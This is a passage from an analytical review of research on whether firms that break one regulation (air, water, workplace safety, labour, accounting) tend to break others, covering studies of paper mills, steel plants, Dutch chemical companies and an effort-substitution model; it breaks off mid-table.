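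The owning company's size, profits, number of other mills and main line of business made no significant difference to a mill's air compliance, so any culture of compliance may belong more to the mill than to the company. These are crude measures, though, and Gray and Shadbegian could not observe how good a company's environmental programme was.

Gray and Shadbegian's *Determinants of Environmental Compliance* again found a link between air and water compliance in the 1990s. In its preliminary results for paper mills, oil refineries and steel mills, plants with water violations were less likely to comply with the air rules. In related work on the same industries, they found that five measures of emissions from 1990 to 2000 were also positively correlated. This is weaker evidence about compliance, because a plant's permits may allow high emissions. Gray and Shadbegian thought the pattern strong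 enough to recommend that air and water regulators talk to each other.

### Steel plants

In *Agency structure and firm culture*, Deily and Gray (2007) compared steel plants' compliance with OSHA and EPA regulations during the 1980s. A plant's compliance with one agency was at most weakly related to its compliance with the other. But plants likely to receive enforcement attention from one agency were also more likely to receive it from the other.

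A regulator looking only at enforcement would have concluded that the same steel plants were in trouble with the two agencies. Both agencies responded in similar ways to how hazardous a plant was, which would lead them to the same plants. Shared attention tends to make violation records look more alike than the underlying behaviour, so it can't explain why compliance with one agency's rules was only weakly linked to compliance with the other's, and the true link was, if anything, weaker.

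How similar the duties are might explain why paper mills show a link and steel plants hardly any, but the evidence is mixed. Air and water compliance may rely on the same engineers, budget and regulator, while someone else at the plant is responsible for ladders and machine guards. That would fit the later results, where air and water compliance went together in a group of industries that included steel. But it doesn't fit the paper mills, where air compliance was linked slightly more strongly to safety than to water compliance.

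The economic state of the two industries is a more likely explanation. Deily and Gray found that a steel plant's environmental compliance depended on its size and its risk of closing, but they did not find this for safety compliance. A plant that expects to shut in two years has little reason to buy pollution equipment that lasts for twenty, but it may still fix a broken guard rail. A factor that strongly affects compliance with one rule but not another weakens the link between the two. Gray and Shadbegian's study of paper mills would have missed this effect because it used only mills with continuous data from 1979 to 1990, which excluded any that closed during that period.

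The two results may also be nearly the same. The raw correlation behind the 14-point gap at paper mills was only 0.116 in size, which could also fairly be described as "at most weakly related." A correlation of this size needs about 285 independent observations to be statistically significant, so the same weak link could be significant in a large sample but not in a small one. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement, with the risk of closure explaining some of the rest.

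Deily and Gray also found that a steel plant's compliance depended on the overall compliance of the company that owned it, in similar ways for both agencies. Yet a plant's safety and pollution records were only weakly related. Both findings could be true if some steel companies were good at safety in all their plants and others were good at controlling pollution in all of theirs. In the terms of the latent-trait models, each company would then have two almost unrelated hidden tendencies. A regulator could learn something about one plant's safety from the company's other plants, but not much from the same plant's emissions.

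### Other violations and false accounts

Air, water and safety rules govern what happens inside a plant, whereas publishing accurate accounts is a reporting duty that falls to different people in the company. In *Profiling*, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) tested whether listed American companies that broke other federal rules were also more likely to misstate their accounts.

Kedia and colleagues collected enforcement records from 1994 to 2011 in four areas: product safety, competition, labour (including workplace safety, pay and discrimination) and the environment. For each year and area, they ranked every company against others in its industry and gave it up to ten points, with ten for the worst tenth. The four scores added up to a yearly maximum of 40. They averaged each company's yearly totals over five years as an index of its past record, and used this index to predict misreporting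 in the following year. Of 12,578 companies, 4,621 had at least one year with a violation.

A company whose index was one standard deviation above the mean was 12.5% more likely to misstate accounts that it later had to correct, 11% more likely to face a private class action over its accounts, and 25% more likely to face enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These are relative increases on small risks. Misreporting that led to SEC enforcement occurred in 476 of the sample's roughly 58,000 company-years, or 0.8%, and a 25% increase brings that to about 1%. The index could help the SEC decide which accounts to read first, but nearly all the companies it flagged would have done nothing that led to enforcement.

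Targeting is less of a concern in this study than in most. SEC enforcement staff told the researchers that they relied mainly on tips from whistleblowers and did not use a database of other agencies' violations. The link also held for corrected accounts and for private lawsuits, which don't depend on whom the SEC chooses to investigate. However, lawyers may look harder at a company that has just been in the news for a product recall.

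The bigger weakness is that the index adds four areas together. A score of ten could mean that a company was the worst in its industry on labour and had a clean record otherwise, or that it had a few violations in every area. So the study can't show which areas' violations are predictive, or whether a company that breaks several kinds of rule is a worse risk than one that breaks a single kind just as often. The environmental part ranks companies by toxic emissions per dollar of sales, because the EPA data that Kedia and colleagues used don't identify violations. A company could therefore score ten without breaking any rule.

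Other work on American firms suggests that the pairs do differ. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019) summarises a study in which companies tended to commit financial misconduct and underpay their workers in the same period, while environmental violations tended to come later. The study's author suggests that underpaying workers saves money immediately, and that companies may look for other costs to cut when manipulating the accounts isn't enough.

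Underpayment and safety violations also became more common when a company was at risk of missing its earnings target. Similarly, *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* cites earlier research by Caskey and Ozel that found more workplace-safety violations at companies that manage their earnings (adjust their accounts to report the profit they want). If money troubles cause these violations, the link between compliance with two duties could be strong in a company's bad years and absent in its good ones. An index averaged over five years, like the one Kedia and colleagues built, would hide this difference between years.

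### Workers' rights in South Africa

In *Measuring Labour Law Violation* (2017), Bhorat, Kanbur and colleagues avoided the problem of uneven detection by using a 2014 survey of South African employees instead of inspection records. They checked whether each worker's conditions met the law on minimum wages, leave and other entitlements such as unemployment insurance. Workers paid less than the minimum wage were also more likely to miss out on the other entitlements.

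This is direct evidence that employers break certain duties together. Because the survey describes jobs, it shows that a worker who suffers one breach is likely to suffer another, but not that an employer who underpays its cleaners also breaks fire-safety rules or files false tax returns. The breaches may also result from a single decision, since an employer who hires someone off the books can avoid the minimum wage, paid leave and insurance contributions at once. Bhorat and colleagues found much higher levels of violation among workers without permanent contracts, and higher levels in small firms and in areas of high unemployment. These differences between jobs presumably explain part of the link between duties.

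Their way of summarising the data is useful beyond South Africa. They multiply H, the share of employees who suffer violations, by A, the average intensity of violation among those employees, to get an overall index. Suppose a country has two duties of equal weight, employers break each of them for half of all workers, and one breach is enough for a worker to count towards H.

| | H | A | Index (H × A) |
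|---|---|---|---|
| The same workers suffer both breaches | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Different workers suffer each breach | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The index is 0.5 in both cases, although the breaches always coincide in one and never in the other. Only H and A show the difference. Any score that adds up a company's violations of different duties, including the scores that regulators publish, also fails to show it.

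Most research on labour law has studied one duty at a time, so it doesn't address whether compliance with one duty predicts compliance with others. Bhorat, Kanbur and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Multi‐Dimensional Labour Law Violation with an Application to South Africa*, point out that this research has often looked almost exclusively at minimum wages.

### Concentration and persistence

A larger body of research counts each company's violations, regardless of which rules it broke. These studies consistently find that a few companies account for a large share of the total. This pattern needs careful examination because people often take it as proof that some companies are lawless.

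The best data come from the Netherlands. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 companies that handle large amounts of dangerous substances. Inspectors from several agencies visit these companies together, usually every one to three years, and check safety, working conditions and environmental protection. Between 2007 and 2021 they made 5,975 inspections and recorded 11,079 violations. About 94% of the companies had at least one violation, and the average was between 19 and 20 per company.

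The worst 11.1% of companies, with more than 40 violations each, accounted for 33.6% of all violations. Extra inspections explain only part of this. According to the article's text, these companies received 19.5% of the inspections, which would mean that the average inspection found about twice as many violations at these companies as at the others. A chart in the article puts their share of inspections at 12.0%, which would make it nearly four times as many. Violations are similarly concentrated in other industries. For example, among 4,036 Dutch inland shipping companies, fewer than 10% committed almost half of the recorded violations.

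None of this shows that companies which break one kind of rule also break others. Four hypothetical companies each have two duties, to store chemicals safely and to report incidents.

| Company | Total violations | Storage / reporting, if companies specialise | Storage / reporting, if violations spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
| Second | 40 | 0 / 40 | 20 / 20 |
| Third | 4 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
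| Fourth | 4 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 2 |

In both versions, two of the four companies commit 91% of the violations. If companies specialise, one with storage violations never has reporting violations, so a regulator that used storage violations to find reporting violations would inspect the wrong companies. If violations spread, a company's storage record predicts its reporting record perfectly. The totals are the same in both versions, so no study of totals can distinguish them.

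Persistent violations also don't show whether a company breaks more than one rule. A company could fail the same check on its fire-extinguishing system at every inspection for 15 years while complying with every other rule.

The companies with the most violations also change over time. Kluin and colleagues used a statistical method to group companies whose violations followed similar paths over time, and seven groups fitted the data best. Three groups, which together contained about 60% of the companies, never averaged more than two violations per inspection. A group of 33 companies started at about nine and fell to about three. Another group, of 36 companies, started with close to the fewest violations but had the most of any group by 2021. More than three-quarters of the companies with over 40 violations were improving. A regulator that ranked companies by their 15-year totals would therefore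 focus much of its effort on companies that had already improved, and might overlook the 36 that were getting worse.

Companies that followed different paths did not differ significantly in their line of business or in whether they held enough dangerous material to fall under the stricter rules. Kluin and colleagues had no data on company size or finances, which might have predicted the paths better. They also could not account for how serious each violation was, so an employee drinking coffee in a room where people handle dangerous substances counts the same as neglect that leads to a devastating fire. If most of a company's 40 violations are as minor as drinking coffee, they may reveal little about whether it would neglect something that matters.

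What a company's past violations predict also depends on whether it is compared with other companies or with its own earlier record. In their 2026 review of studies that followed companies over time, Kluin and colleagues describe one in which companies with past workplace-safety violations had more violations later than other companies did. Yet each company's own violations tended to fall over the years, perhaps because OSHA had caught the earlier ones.

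### Specialists or generalists?

Of the 33 studies in the 2026 review, only one, by Baucus and Near in 1991, analysed offending by type. Others covered several types but combined them before analysis. This description is slightly unfair to the study by Kedia and colleagues, which is one of the 33. It pooled four types of violation but used them to predict false accounts, which is itself a test across types.

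Baucus and Near studied court cases against Fortune 500 companies, including cases about competition law and product liability. They found that most features that predicted one type of offence also predicted the others, with some exceptions for competition law. Kluin and colleagues read this as some evidence that companies are generalists. Competition law is a plausible exception because a company needs willing rivals to fix prices.

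But the same factor can predict two kinds of offence even when different firms commit them. Suppose that among 100 large companies, 20 break competition law and a different 20 break product-safety law, while among 100 small ones, five break the first and a different five break the second. Large companies are four times as likely to commit each offence, so size predicts both. Yet no company breaks both laws, when about four would do so by chance. Baucus and Near's result is therefore consistent with firms breaking many kinds of law, but also with large firms each breaking only one kind.

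To test whether companies specialise in one type of offence, a researcher needs companies with at least two offences each, and convictions are too rare to provide many such companies. According to Kluin and colleagues, Baucus and Near's sample included 88 convicted companies, of which 26 had more than one conviction. That is far too few to measure specialisation reliably across several types of offence.

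Two other studies in the review suggest that a single tendency to break rules is too simple an explanation. McKendall and Wagner split environmental violations into serious and less serious ones and found that different features of companies predicted each. Simpson split competition law violations the same way and found that companies in industries where manufacturing added more value committed more trivial violations but fewer serious ones, although measures of pressure on profits had similar effects on both. A record of many minor breaches may therefore be a poor guide to serious ones, even under the same statute.

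The Dutch chemical data could come much closer to an answer, though the 2025 study analysed only totals across all inspection topics. The register distinguishes 175 topics, which Kluin and colleagues grouped into 12, including the storage of hazardous substances, incident reporting and emergency plans. Inspectors had checked the average company on ten of the 12 at least once. Because the register records what inspectors checked and found at each visit, a researcher could leave unchecked duties blank instead of entering zeros. Joint inspections also remove one source of false specialisation. The 11,079 violations at 567 companies would provide enough repeat offenders to calculate how often companies that break storage rules also break incident-reporting rules.

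## Shared causes inside the firm

A *common cause* is a feature of a firm, such as the quality of its management, that affects its compliance with several duties. It is the most obvious reason for a link between duties, but that link is weaker than the link between each duty and the cause. If management quality has a correlation of 0.4 with compliance on duty A and 0.4 with compliance on duty B, and nothing else connects the two duties, the correlation between compliance with A and compliance with B is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

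The same calculation also gives the strength a shared cause would need to produce an observed correlation. Air and safety compliance at American paper mills had a correlation of 0.116, which a single cause could produce if its correlation with each was about 0.34. Compliance with two duties can therefore be weakly correlated even when one cause matters a good deal to both.

### Five possible causes

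| Common cause | Duties it should link | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared staff and control systems | Duties that the same people or procedures cover | Equally strong links between duties that separate teams handle |
| Management competence | Complicated duties, even where a breach saves nothing | Failures only where breaking the rule pays |
| Old equipment | Duties that depend on the same machinery | No improvement after the firm replaces the machinery |
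| Financial pressure | Duties that cost money soon | Equally many violations in good and bad years |
| Leaders' tolerance of rule-breaking | Nearly all duties, including cheap and simple ones | No change when the leaders change |

Some controls cover a whole company. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* lists codes of conduct, personnel policies and internal audit departments, and a fault in any of them could affect both the accounts and the factories. In the research it cites, American drug companies that failed government inspections were more likely to restate (publicly correct) their accounts, but Taiwanese companies with weak controls over their operations were not. A company may run separate systems for its factories and its accounts.

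Incompetent managers should fail at complicated duties even when the company gains nothing from the failure. In *Noncompliance with Non-Accounting Securities Regulations and GAAP Violations*, Choi, Young and Zhang studied companies the SEC penalised between 2003 and 2012 for breaches unrelated to accounting, such as insider trading or misleading investors about a product. These companies restated their accounts more often than similar companies, but only after the breach began. If the managers had been incompetent for years, the accounts should have contained more errors before the breach too. The timing suggests that something at the company changed, although Choi and colleagues could not rule out that the SEC's inquiries prompted some of the restatements.

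One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell incompetence from dishonesty. At Sequenom, which was developing a prenatal test for Down syndrome, an officer in the research department falsified test results. The company later restated three years of accounts because of classification errors and weak financial controls. The falsification was dishonest, but the accounting errors may have been honest mistakes, and poor supervision could have allowed both.

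Old equipment should link a narrower set of duties, since it could explain why a plant breaks several emission limits but not why it files its reports late. Shimshack and Ward found that when regulators enforce the limit on one pollutant, a plant's response also depends on its risk of breaking the limit on another pollutant from the same production process. In *Compliance and Enforcement*, a study of steel plants, Gray and Deily (1996) used each plant's equipment to estimate the cost of meeting the air rules, and found that plants with higher costs complied less often. Larger plants also complied less often, perhaps because they had more emission sources that could break down.

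Low profits by themselves don't predict violations well, even though a company that is short of money may postpone maintenance, leave a safety job vacant and stop paying for overtime, all in the same quarter. Gray and Deily found no significant effect of steel companies' profits on air compliance, and in a review, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) mention only a weak tendency for more profitable firms to have fewer violations. In the data that Kedia and colleagues collected, companies with more violations were more profitable, though they were also larger. The effect of competition is also unclear. As Chen, Su and colleagues point out, it could push managers to cut corners, or it could make them more careful because customers can leave a company that misbehaves.

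Leaders who tolerate rule-breaking could weaken compliance with nearly every rule. Kedia and colleagues describe companies whose managers care more about whether staff finish a job than about how they do it, and where new employees get used to small breaches before committing larger ones. The opposite, a "culture of compliance", might explain the paper mills' records. If a plant's owner sets the culture, compliance should change when another company buys the plant. But according to Gray and Shadbegian's review, earlier research found that changes of ownership had little effect.

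### Where decisions are made

A common cause can link compliance with two duties only if it affects both. Carelessness at head office may affect every plant, whereas a careless plant manager affects only one.

To test whether the head office influences compliance, Gray and Deily followed 41 American steel plants from 1980 to 1989. They counted a plant as compliant in a given year only if it complied with the air rules in all four quarters, and plants met that standard in 38% of plant-years. A plant was more likely to comply if its owner's other plants had complied the year before. The odds were about five times as high if all the other plants had complied as if none had (a coefficient of about 1.6 on the log-odds scale). For example, a plant with a 30% chance of complying if none had would have a 68% chance if all had.

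Gray and Deily read this as a sign of a general company attitude to compliance. If so, the attitude may not have lasted long. The owner's average record over all earlier years was a weaker predictor than its record in the previous year, and was not statistically significant. A budget or a particular executive would fit that pattern better than a permanent culture. But the long-run estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as that of the previous year's record.

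Steel plants complied more often if their owner had no other steel plant. Gray and Deily suggest that the senior managers of these companies were more likely to live near the plant and wanted to avoid embarrassment. This result is less certain because Gray and Deily had to estimate some of the financial data for these companies.

Environmental audits, the voluntary checks that companies make of their own compliance, offer another way to study whether compliance is decided at the parent company or at each facility. An earlier study that measured auditing at the parent company found better compliance with air rules, but another that measured it at each facility found no lasting effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, asked whether the level of measurement could explain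 the different results. They used notices that Michigan facilities filed before an audit. Filing protected a facility from penalties for any violations it found.

At about 90% of the 171 firms with several facilities, either every facility filed a notice or none did. This is weak evidence of central control, because audits were rare. Only 4% of the 2,811 facilities in the second part of the study filed a notice, so at most of these firms probably no facility did. At the 16 firms with mixed outcomes, 69 facilities filed a notice and 71 did not. Outcomes were more often mixed at firms whose facilities made different products or fell under different environmental programmes, as one would expect if firms tailored the decision to each site.

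Evans and colleagues then tested whether facilities that filed a notice between 1998 and 2003 were more likely to comply with the air rules in all of the 12 quarters from spring 2004. They were at first, but the association disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether the owner was publicly traded and whether it had more than one facility in the state. The new estimate was too imprecise to show that audits have no effect. The study also did not test parent-level auditing on the same facilities, so it can't show which level predicts compliance better.

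If different teams make the decisions about different duties, compliance with two duties should be more closely linked when one team handles both than when they are split between teams. Suppose compliance with each duty has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the team responsible. If one team handles both duties, the correlation between compliance with one and compliance with the other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If two teams handle them, and the teams' quality has a correlation of 0.2 because the same company hires both, it falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.

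Deily and Gray found a weak link between safety and pollution compliance at steel plants, which fits this prediction better than the paper mills' records do, but neither study recorded who was responsible for each duty. A better test would follow companies that merge or split their compliance teams and check whether the link between the same two duties changes.

At an AI developer, the same people may write the safety framework and the transparency reports, while security engineers protect the model weights. A late transparency report would then be stronger evidence of problems with the framework than with security.

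### Whether firms learn beyond the rule they broke

After a violation, a firm may fix only the fault the inspector found, or it may look for similar faults elsewhere. A factory with no procedure for storing hazardous materials could just write one, or it could also train the workers who handle the materials and so avoid breaking a different clause later.

Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, used OSHA records on 2,965 listed American manufacturers from 2000 to 2014 to test how the number of violations a company had accumulated related to its violations the following year.

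| Type of later violation | Average per 10,000 employees per year | Change with one more past violation |
|---|---|---|
| Same clause as before | 0.034 | 7% lower |
| A different clause | 1.099 | 3% higher |
| All violations | 1.133 | 2% higher |

Because repeat violations of the same clause are rare, the absolute increase in violations of other clauses was about 12 times as large as the decrease in repeats. Recent violations were a stronger predictor. One more violation in the previous year was associated with 0.46 more violations of other clauses per 10,000 employees, or 42% of the average.

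These results don't show that fixing one hazard creates another, because Fan and colleagues' main analysis still largely compares different companies, even after allowing for size, industry, number of inspections and several other differences. Companies with many past violations may be badly run, which would make them more likely to break other clauses. But bad management would also make them more likely to break the same clause again, and they did so less often. This suggests that companies correct the cited fault without improving their compliance with other clauses. OSHA requires companies to correct the fault it cites and punishes repeats more severely, so a company has more reason to fix that fault than to look for others.

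The link between past violations and later ones was weaker at companies that had paid larger fines. It was about half as strong when a company's average past fine was one standard deviation higher. There was no such link at companies certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary safety-management standard. Certification requires companies to keep looking for faults, and outside bodies check periodically that they do. However, companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already have been better at learning from mistakes. For most companies, a regulator should not take one corrected fault as a sign that anything else has improved.

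### Executives who backdated options

Leaders' attitudes are difficult to measure, but stock option grants provide unusually good evidence of them. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies backdated their grants by choosing an earlier day when the price had been low and recording it as the grant date, which secretly raised the executive's pay.

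Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015) found in *Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior* that companies whose chief executives benefited from backdating were also more likely to commit financial fraud to overstate earnings. The misconduct was concentrated in companies that had hired their chief executive from outside.

An earlier version, *Unethical Culture, Suspect CEOs and Corporate Misbehavior* (2013), identified the executives by looking for chief executives with at least 30% of their option grants or exercises on the most favourable day of the month. With about 21 trading days in a month, chance would produce about 5%. This gave 249 executives, plus 12 more named in enforcement actions or settlements. At HealthSouth, which inflated its earnings by $1.4 billion, six of the chief executive's ten grants before the rules tightened in 2002 fell on the best day of the month.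 If the dates had been random, the chance of at least six would have been about two in a million.

Two comparisons in the earlier version help separate the leader's influence from the company's. First, companies that hired one of these executives from outside then increased their earnings management and acquisitions relative to similar companies that also changed their chief executive. A long-standing company culture would not produce that increase. Second, Biggerstaff and colleagues examined 178 companies that appeared to have backdated options only for employees below the top executives. These companies also had false dates in their records, but they showed no sign of the other misbehaviour, as they should have if weak record-keeping were the common cause.

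This is the best evidence here that a leader can link different kinds of misconduct, but the kinds are fairly similar. Backdated options and overstated earnings both involve false financial information, and both can enrich an executive who owns shares and options. Someone willing to cheat shareholders for personal gain won't necessarily neglect machine guards. Also, some of the behaviour in the earlier version was legal, such as buying too many companies or narrowly beating analysts' forecasts.

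Kedia and colleagues looked at more distant areas of law. They followed chief executives who moved from one company to another and found that the executive affected the risk of false accounts. But a company's past record on product safety, competition, labour and the environment still helped to predict false accounts after they controlled for who was in charge. Part of what links compliance across these areas therefore seems to remain at the company when the chief executive leaves.

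### Culture or financial pressure?

Comparing a company's violations across years can separate the effects of culture from those of financial pressure. A lasting culture of rule-breaking would keep violations high in both good and bad financial years, while financial pressure would raise them in bad years, mainly for rules that cost money to follow.

Raghunandan (2021) made this comparison for wage theft, such as unpaid overtime, and found that large American companies were about 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally in years when they only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* cites this research as evidence of shared incentives. A permanent culture can't explain why the same company would underpay workers more in some years than in others. The pressure comes from having to meet a target rather than from low profits,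 which may be why a company's level of profit is a poor guide to its violations.

Culture still seemed to matter. Companies with a recent record of other violations responded more strongly to pressure to meet a forecast. Companies with weak controls over financial reporting did not, which is evidence against shared control systems as the explanation.

Pressure can also lead a company to break one rule while complying with another. While their wage theft was undetected, companies were nearly 45% less likely to commit financial misconduct, perhaps because the money they saved on wages reduced their need to falsify accounts. Once caught, they became slightly more likely to commit it than companies with no wage theft. A researcher who combined the years before and after detection would find almost no link between wage theft and financial misconduct.

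Raghunandan found no significant link between financial misconduct and penalties for safety, environmental or consumer violations. This seems to contradict both Kedia and colleagues and the restatement study that cites the wage research. In that study, which covers 48,946 company-years, companies with a regulatory penalty were 1.5 percentage points more likely to restate their accounts in the same year (the average was 8.7%) and 7.5 points more likely to do so in some later year (the average was 22%).

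The disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison. The restatement study, like most of the work by Kedia and colleagues, compares different companies, while Raghunandan compares each company with itself. All three results could be true if some companies are worse than others at both safety and accounting year after year, but their accounts don't get worse in the particular year of a safety penalty. (Penalties often come well after the violation, which would also blur a comparison between years.)

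Financial pressure therefore better explains the connection between wages and earnings. Lasting differences between companies more plausibly explain the looser connection between accounts and safety or pollution, but these could be differences in competence as easily as in culture. Checking compliance with cheap, simple duties, such as displaying a required safety notice, would help to tell these causes apart. Incompetent managers can usually put up a notice, and a company under financial pressure saves no money by leaving it down. If companies that neglect such duties also break expensive and complicated rules, their leaders' attitude becomes a much more likely cause.

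## When effort on one duty reduces effort on another

Good management can improve a firm's record on several duties at once, but managers have limited time and money. A plant that spends its budget on cleaner air may have little left for machine guards. *Substitution* occurs when a firm shifts effort towards one duty and so complies less well with another. It is a negative *cross-programme effect*, which is a change in compliance with one set of rules caused by enforcement of another. These effects can also be positive, for example when an engineer hired to deal with the air rules also fixes the plant's waste storage.

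### A model with two duties

The expected-penalty account considers each duty separately, so it doesn't cover cases where effort on one duty reduces effort on another. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how people divide their effort between competing tasks. Effah, Qi and Zhang (2024), in *The Unseen Cost of Green Policies*, apply the idea to firms that must both cut pollution and keep workers safe.

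In a simple version, a firm puts effort e₁ into one duty and e₂ into another. Each unit of effort saves the firm b₁ or b₂ in expected penalties. The total cost of the effort is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

where k, a number between −1 and 1, measures how work on one duty changes the cost of work on the other. If k is positive, each duty makes the other more expensive. The firm adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

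b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Solving the two equations together gives

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

and the same formula for e₁ with the subscripts swapped. Suppose that b₂ stays at 1 while a regulator gets tougher on duty 1 and raises b₁ from 1 to 1.5.

| k | Effort on duty 1 | Effort on duty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| 0 | Rises from 1 to 1.5 | Stays at 1 |
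| −0.5 | Rises from 2 to 2.67 | Rises from 2 to 2.33 |

When k is 0.5, the firm halves its effort on duty 2, although the penalty for neglecting that duty and the chance of getting caught have not changed. The regulator in charge of duty 2 would have to raise b₂ from 1 to 1.25 to restore the old level of effort. If b₁ rose to 2 and b₂ stayed at 1, the firm would stop working on duty 2.

If a regulator can easily check duty 1 but rarely notices a breach of duty 2, b₁ will be much larger than b₂. If k is also positive, the firm will neglect duty 2, both because effort on duty 2 saves little and because effort on duty 1 has made it more expensive.

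### What makes k positive or negative

Liu (2008), in *Essays on Environmental Policies Under Incomplete Enforcement*, reached a similar result for a plant that must limit two pollutants and faces separate inspections and fines for each. Tougher enforcement on one pollutant reduces the plant's emissions of the other if cutting the first makes the other cheaper to cut, and increases them if it makes the other more expensive to cut.

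k is negative when the work overlaps. Liu's examples include pollution-control equipment that also reduces other emissions, cleaner raw materials, and new staff with general expertise in pollution control. These are the same shared staff and systems that can make compliance with two duties go together across firms.

k can be positive for physical reasons. A pollutant that doesn't go up the chimney has to go somewhere, and Liu cites research by Sigman and by Gamper-Rabindran in which changes in regulation led firms to move pollutants from the air to water or landfill. It can also be positive because of money. Air filters and guard rails have nothing to do with each other technically, but a firm that can't borrow has to pay for both from the same budget. A firm with plenty of credit can buy the filters without touching the safety budget, so the same two duties could have a k near zero at a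 large company and well above zero at a small one.

k may also change over time. In the month after an air inspector finds a serious fault, the plant's only environmental engineer may have no time for the waste records. A year later the plant may have hired a second engineer, who improves both.

### Air pollution and hazardous waste

Liu tested the model on 12 quarters of data from 1,148 Michigan facilities covered by both the Clean Air Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal law on hazardous waste. Regulators inspected facilities under the waste rules just 236 times, and 46% of the inspected facilities complied. Because regulators knew whether a facility complied with those rules only when they inspected it, Liu estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of compliance together.

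One more air inspection in the previous year was associated with a 17.7-percentage-point higher chance of complying with the waste rules. Air penalties in either of the previous two years were also associated with better waste compliance. Both results suggest a negative k.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The result for air inspections was significant only at the 10% level, and air inspections a year earlier had no detectable effect. A waste inspection in the previous year had no detectable effect on waste compliance either, and one in the year before that raised it by 6.6 points. The estimates therefore imply that an air inspection improved waste compliance nearly three times as much as a waste inspection did, which would be surprising. With only 236 observations of compliance, chance could easily produce a pattern like this. Liu also compared different facilities, so the result might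 reflect lasting differences between them.

Liu (2012), in *Analysis of Firm Compliance with Multiple Environmental Regulations*, examined the opposite direction, using data on 5,849 US facilities from 2001 to 2010 to study how waste enforcement affected the number of months a year in which they complied with the air rules. Each waste inspection in the previous year was associated with 0.05 fewer months of air compliance, or about a day and a half. Waste penalties were also associated with worse air compliance. When the predicted probability of a waste inspection was 10 percentage points higher, air compliance was lower by about a quarter of a month. Liu concluded that firms substitute between the two programmes and that regulators should coordinate.

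The same regression can be used to check this conclusion because it also estimates the effect of air inspections on air compliance. Each air inspection was associated with 0.03 fewer months of air compliance, although the effect should be positive or at worst zero. When Liu left the predicted probabilities of inspection out of the regression, each air inspection was associated with 0.05 fewer months of air compliance and each waste inspection with 0.03 fewer. Taken literally, these estimates mean that an air inspection reduces a plant's air compliance more than a waste inspection does.

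Liu offered two explanations for the result on air inspections. Regulators may target plants with bad records, or plants may relax after an inspection because they don't expect another one soon. Both are reasonable, but targeting could explain the result on waste inspections just as well. If waste inspectors target plants with bad waste records, and plants that break waste rules also tend to break air rules, then waste inspections will be associated with poor air compliance even if they have no effect on it. The regression would then show apparent substitution.

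Researchers usually guard against this problem by including facility fixed effects, which compare each plant only with itself over time. Liu left them out of the 2012 version because they would have absorbed every plant characteristic that doesn't change. Without them, the regression also compares complicated plants with simple ones. Plants covered by the Clean Water Act complied with the air rules for 0.58 fewer months a year than other plants, and plants that had to report toxic releases complied for 0.51 fewer. Liu counted these gaps as further evidence of substitution. But a plant with waste water and toxic chemicals probably also has more equipment that can break down and put it in breach of the air rules.

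(There is also a mistake somewhere in the description of the data. Liu reports that the average plant complied for more than ten months a year and that about a quarter of the plants never complied in the whole decade. If a quarter never complied, the average could be at most about nine months.)

The published version, *Analysis of Firm Compliance with Multiple Environmental regulations* (Liu, 2013), does use fixed effects and still finds substitution. Plants complied less with the air rules when their waste penalties rose and when waste inspections of other facilities rose. In this version, Liu does not highlight the effect of inspections of the plant itself, which produced the figure of 0.05 months.

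The result for other facilities is more convincing, since regulators don't decide whether to inspect a plant based on a neighboring plant's air record. But the regulator's limited budget, rather than the firm's, could also explain the substitution. If a state moves staff from air inspections to waste inspections, plants may put less effort into controlling air pollution because they expect fewer visits from air inspectors.

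Liu suggested that the Michigan and national results might differ because one study measured waste compliance and the other measured air compliance. The two-duty model gives a reason to doubt this, because a one-unit increase in b₁ changes e₂ by −k / (1 − k²), and a one-unit increase in b₂ changes e₁ by the same amount. In Liu's more general model, the two effects also always have the same sign. If air enforcement improves waste compliance at a plant, waste enforcement should improve air compliance there too. So either Michigan's plants are unusual, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. Given the problems with both estimates, it seems unsafe to infer the sign of k for air and waste from them.

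### Climate and air rules and workplace safety

Effah and colleagues avoid some of these problems by studying new rules instead of inspections. A new rule applies to every plant it covers, whatever the plant's safety record, so safety inspectors' targeting doesn't decide which plants face it. They looked at three changes:

- In 2013, California began to require industrial plants and power stations that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to hold a permit for each tonne.
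- In 1990, amendments to the Clean Air Act put 137 counties in breach of at least one additional air-quality standard. Plants in such counties face stricter pollution limits and often have to install new equipment.
- Between 1987 and 2021, the federal government revised its air-quality standards several times, and more counties fell into breach.

For each rule change, they used a *difference-in-differences* design. They measured how the number of workplace-safety violations in OSHA's records changed at plants that came under the stricter rules, then subtracted the change over the same period at plants that did not.

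| Stricter rule | Plant-years in the sample | Average safety violations per plant-year | Increase in violations relative to other plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's carbon market, 2013 | 1,303 | 4.3 | 114% to 149% |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | 3,670 | 7.6 | 83% to 99% |
| Counties newly in breach, 1987–2021 | 12,199 | 6.1 | 36% to 46% |

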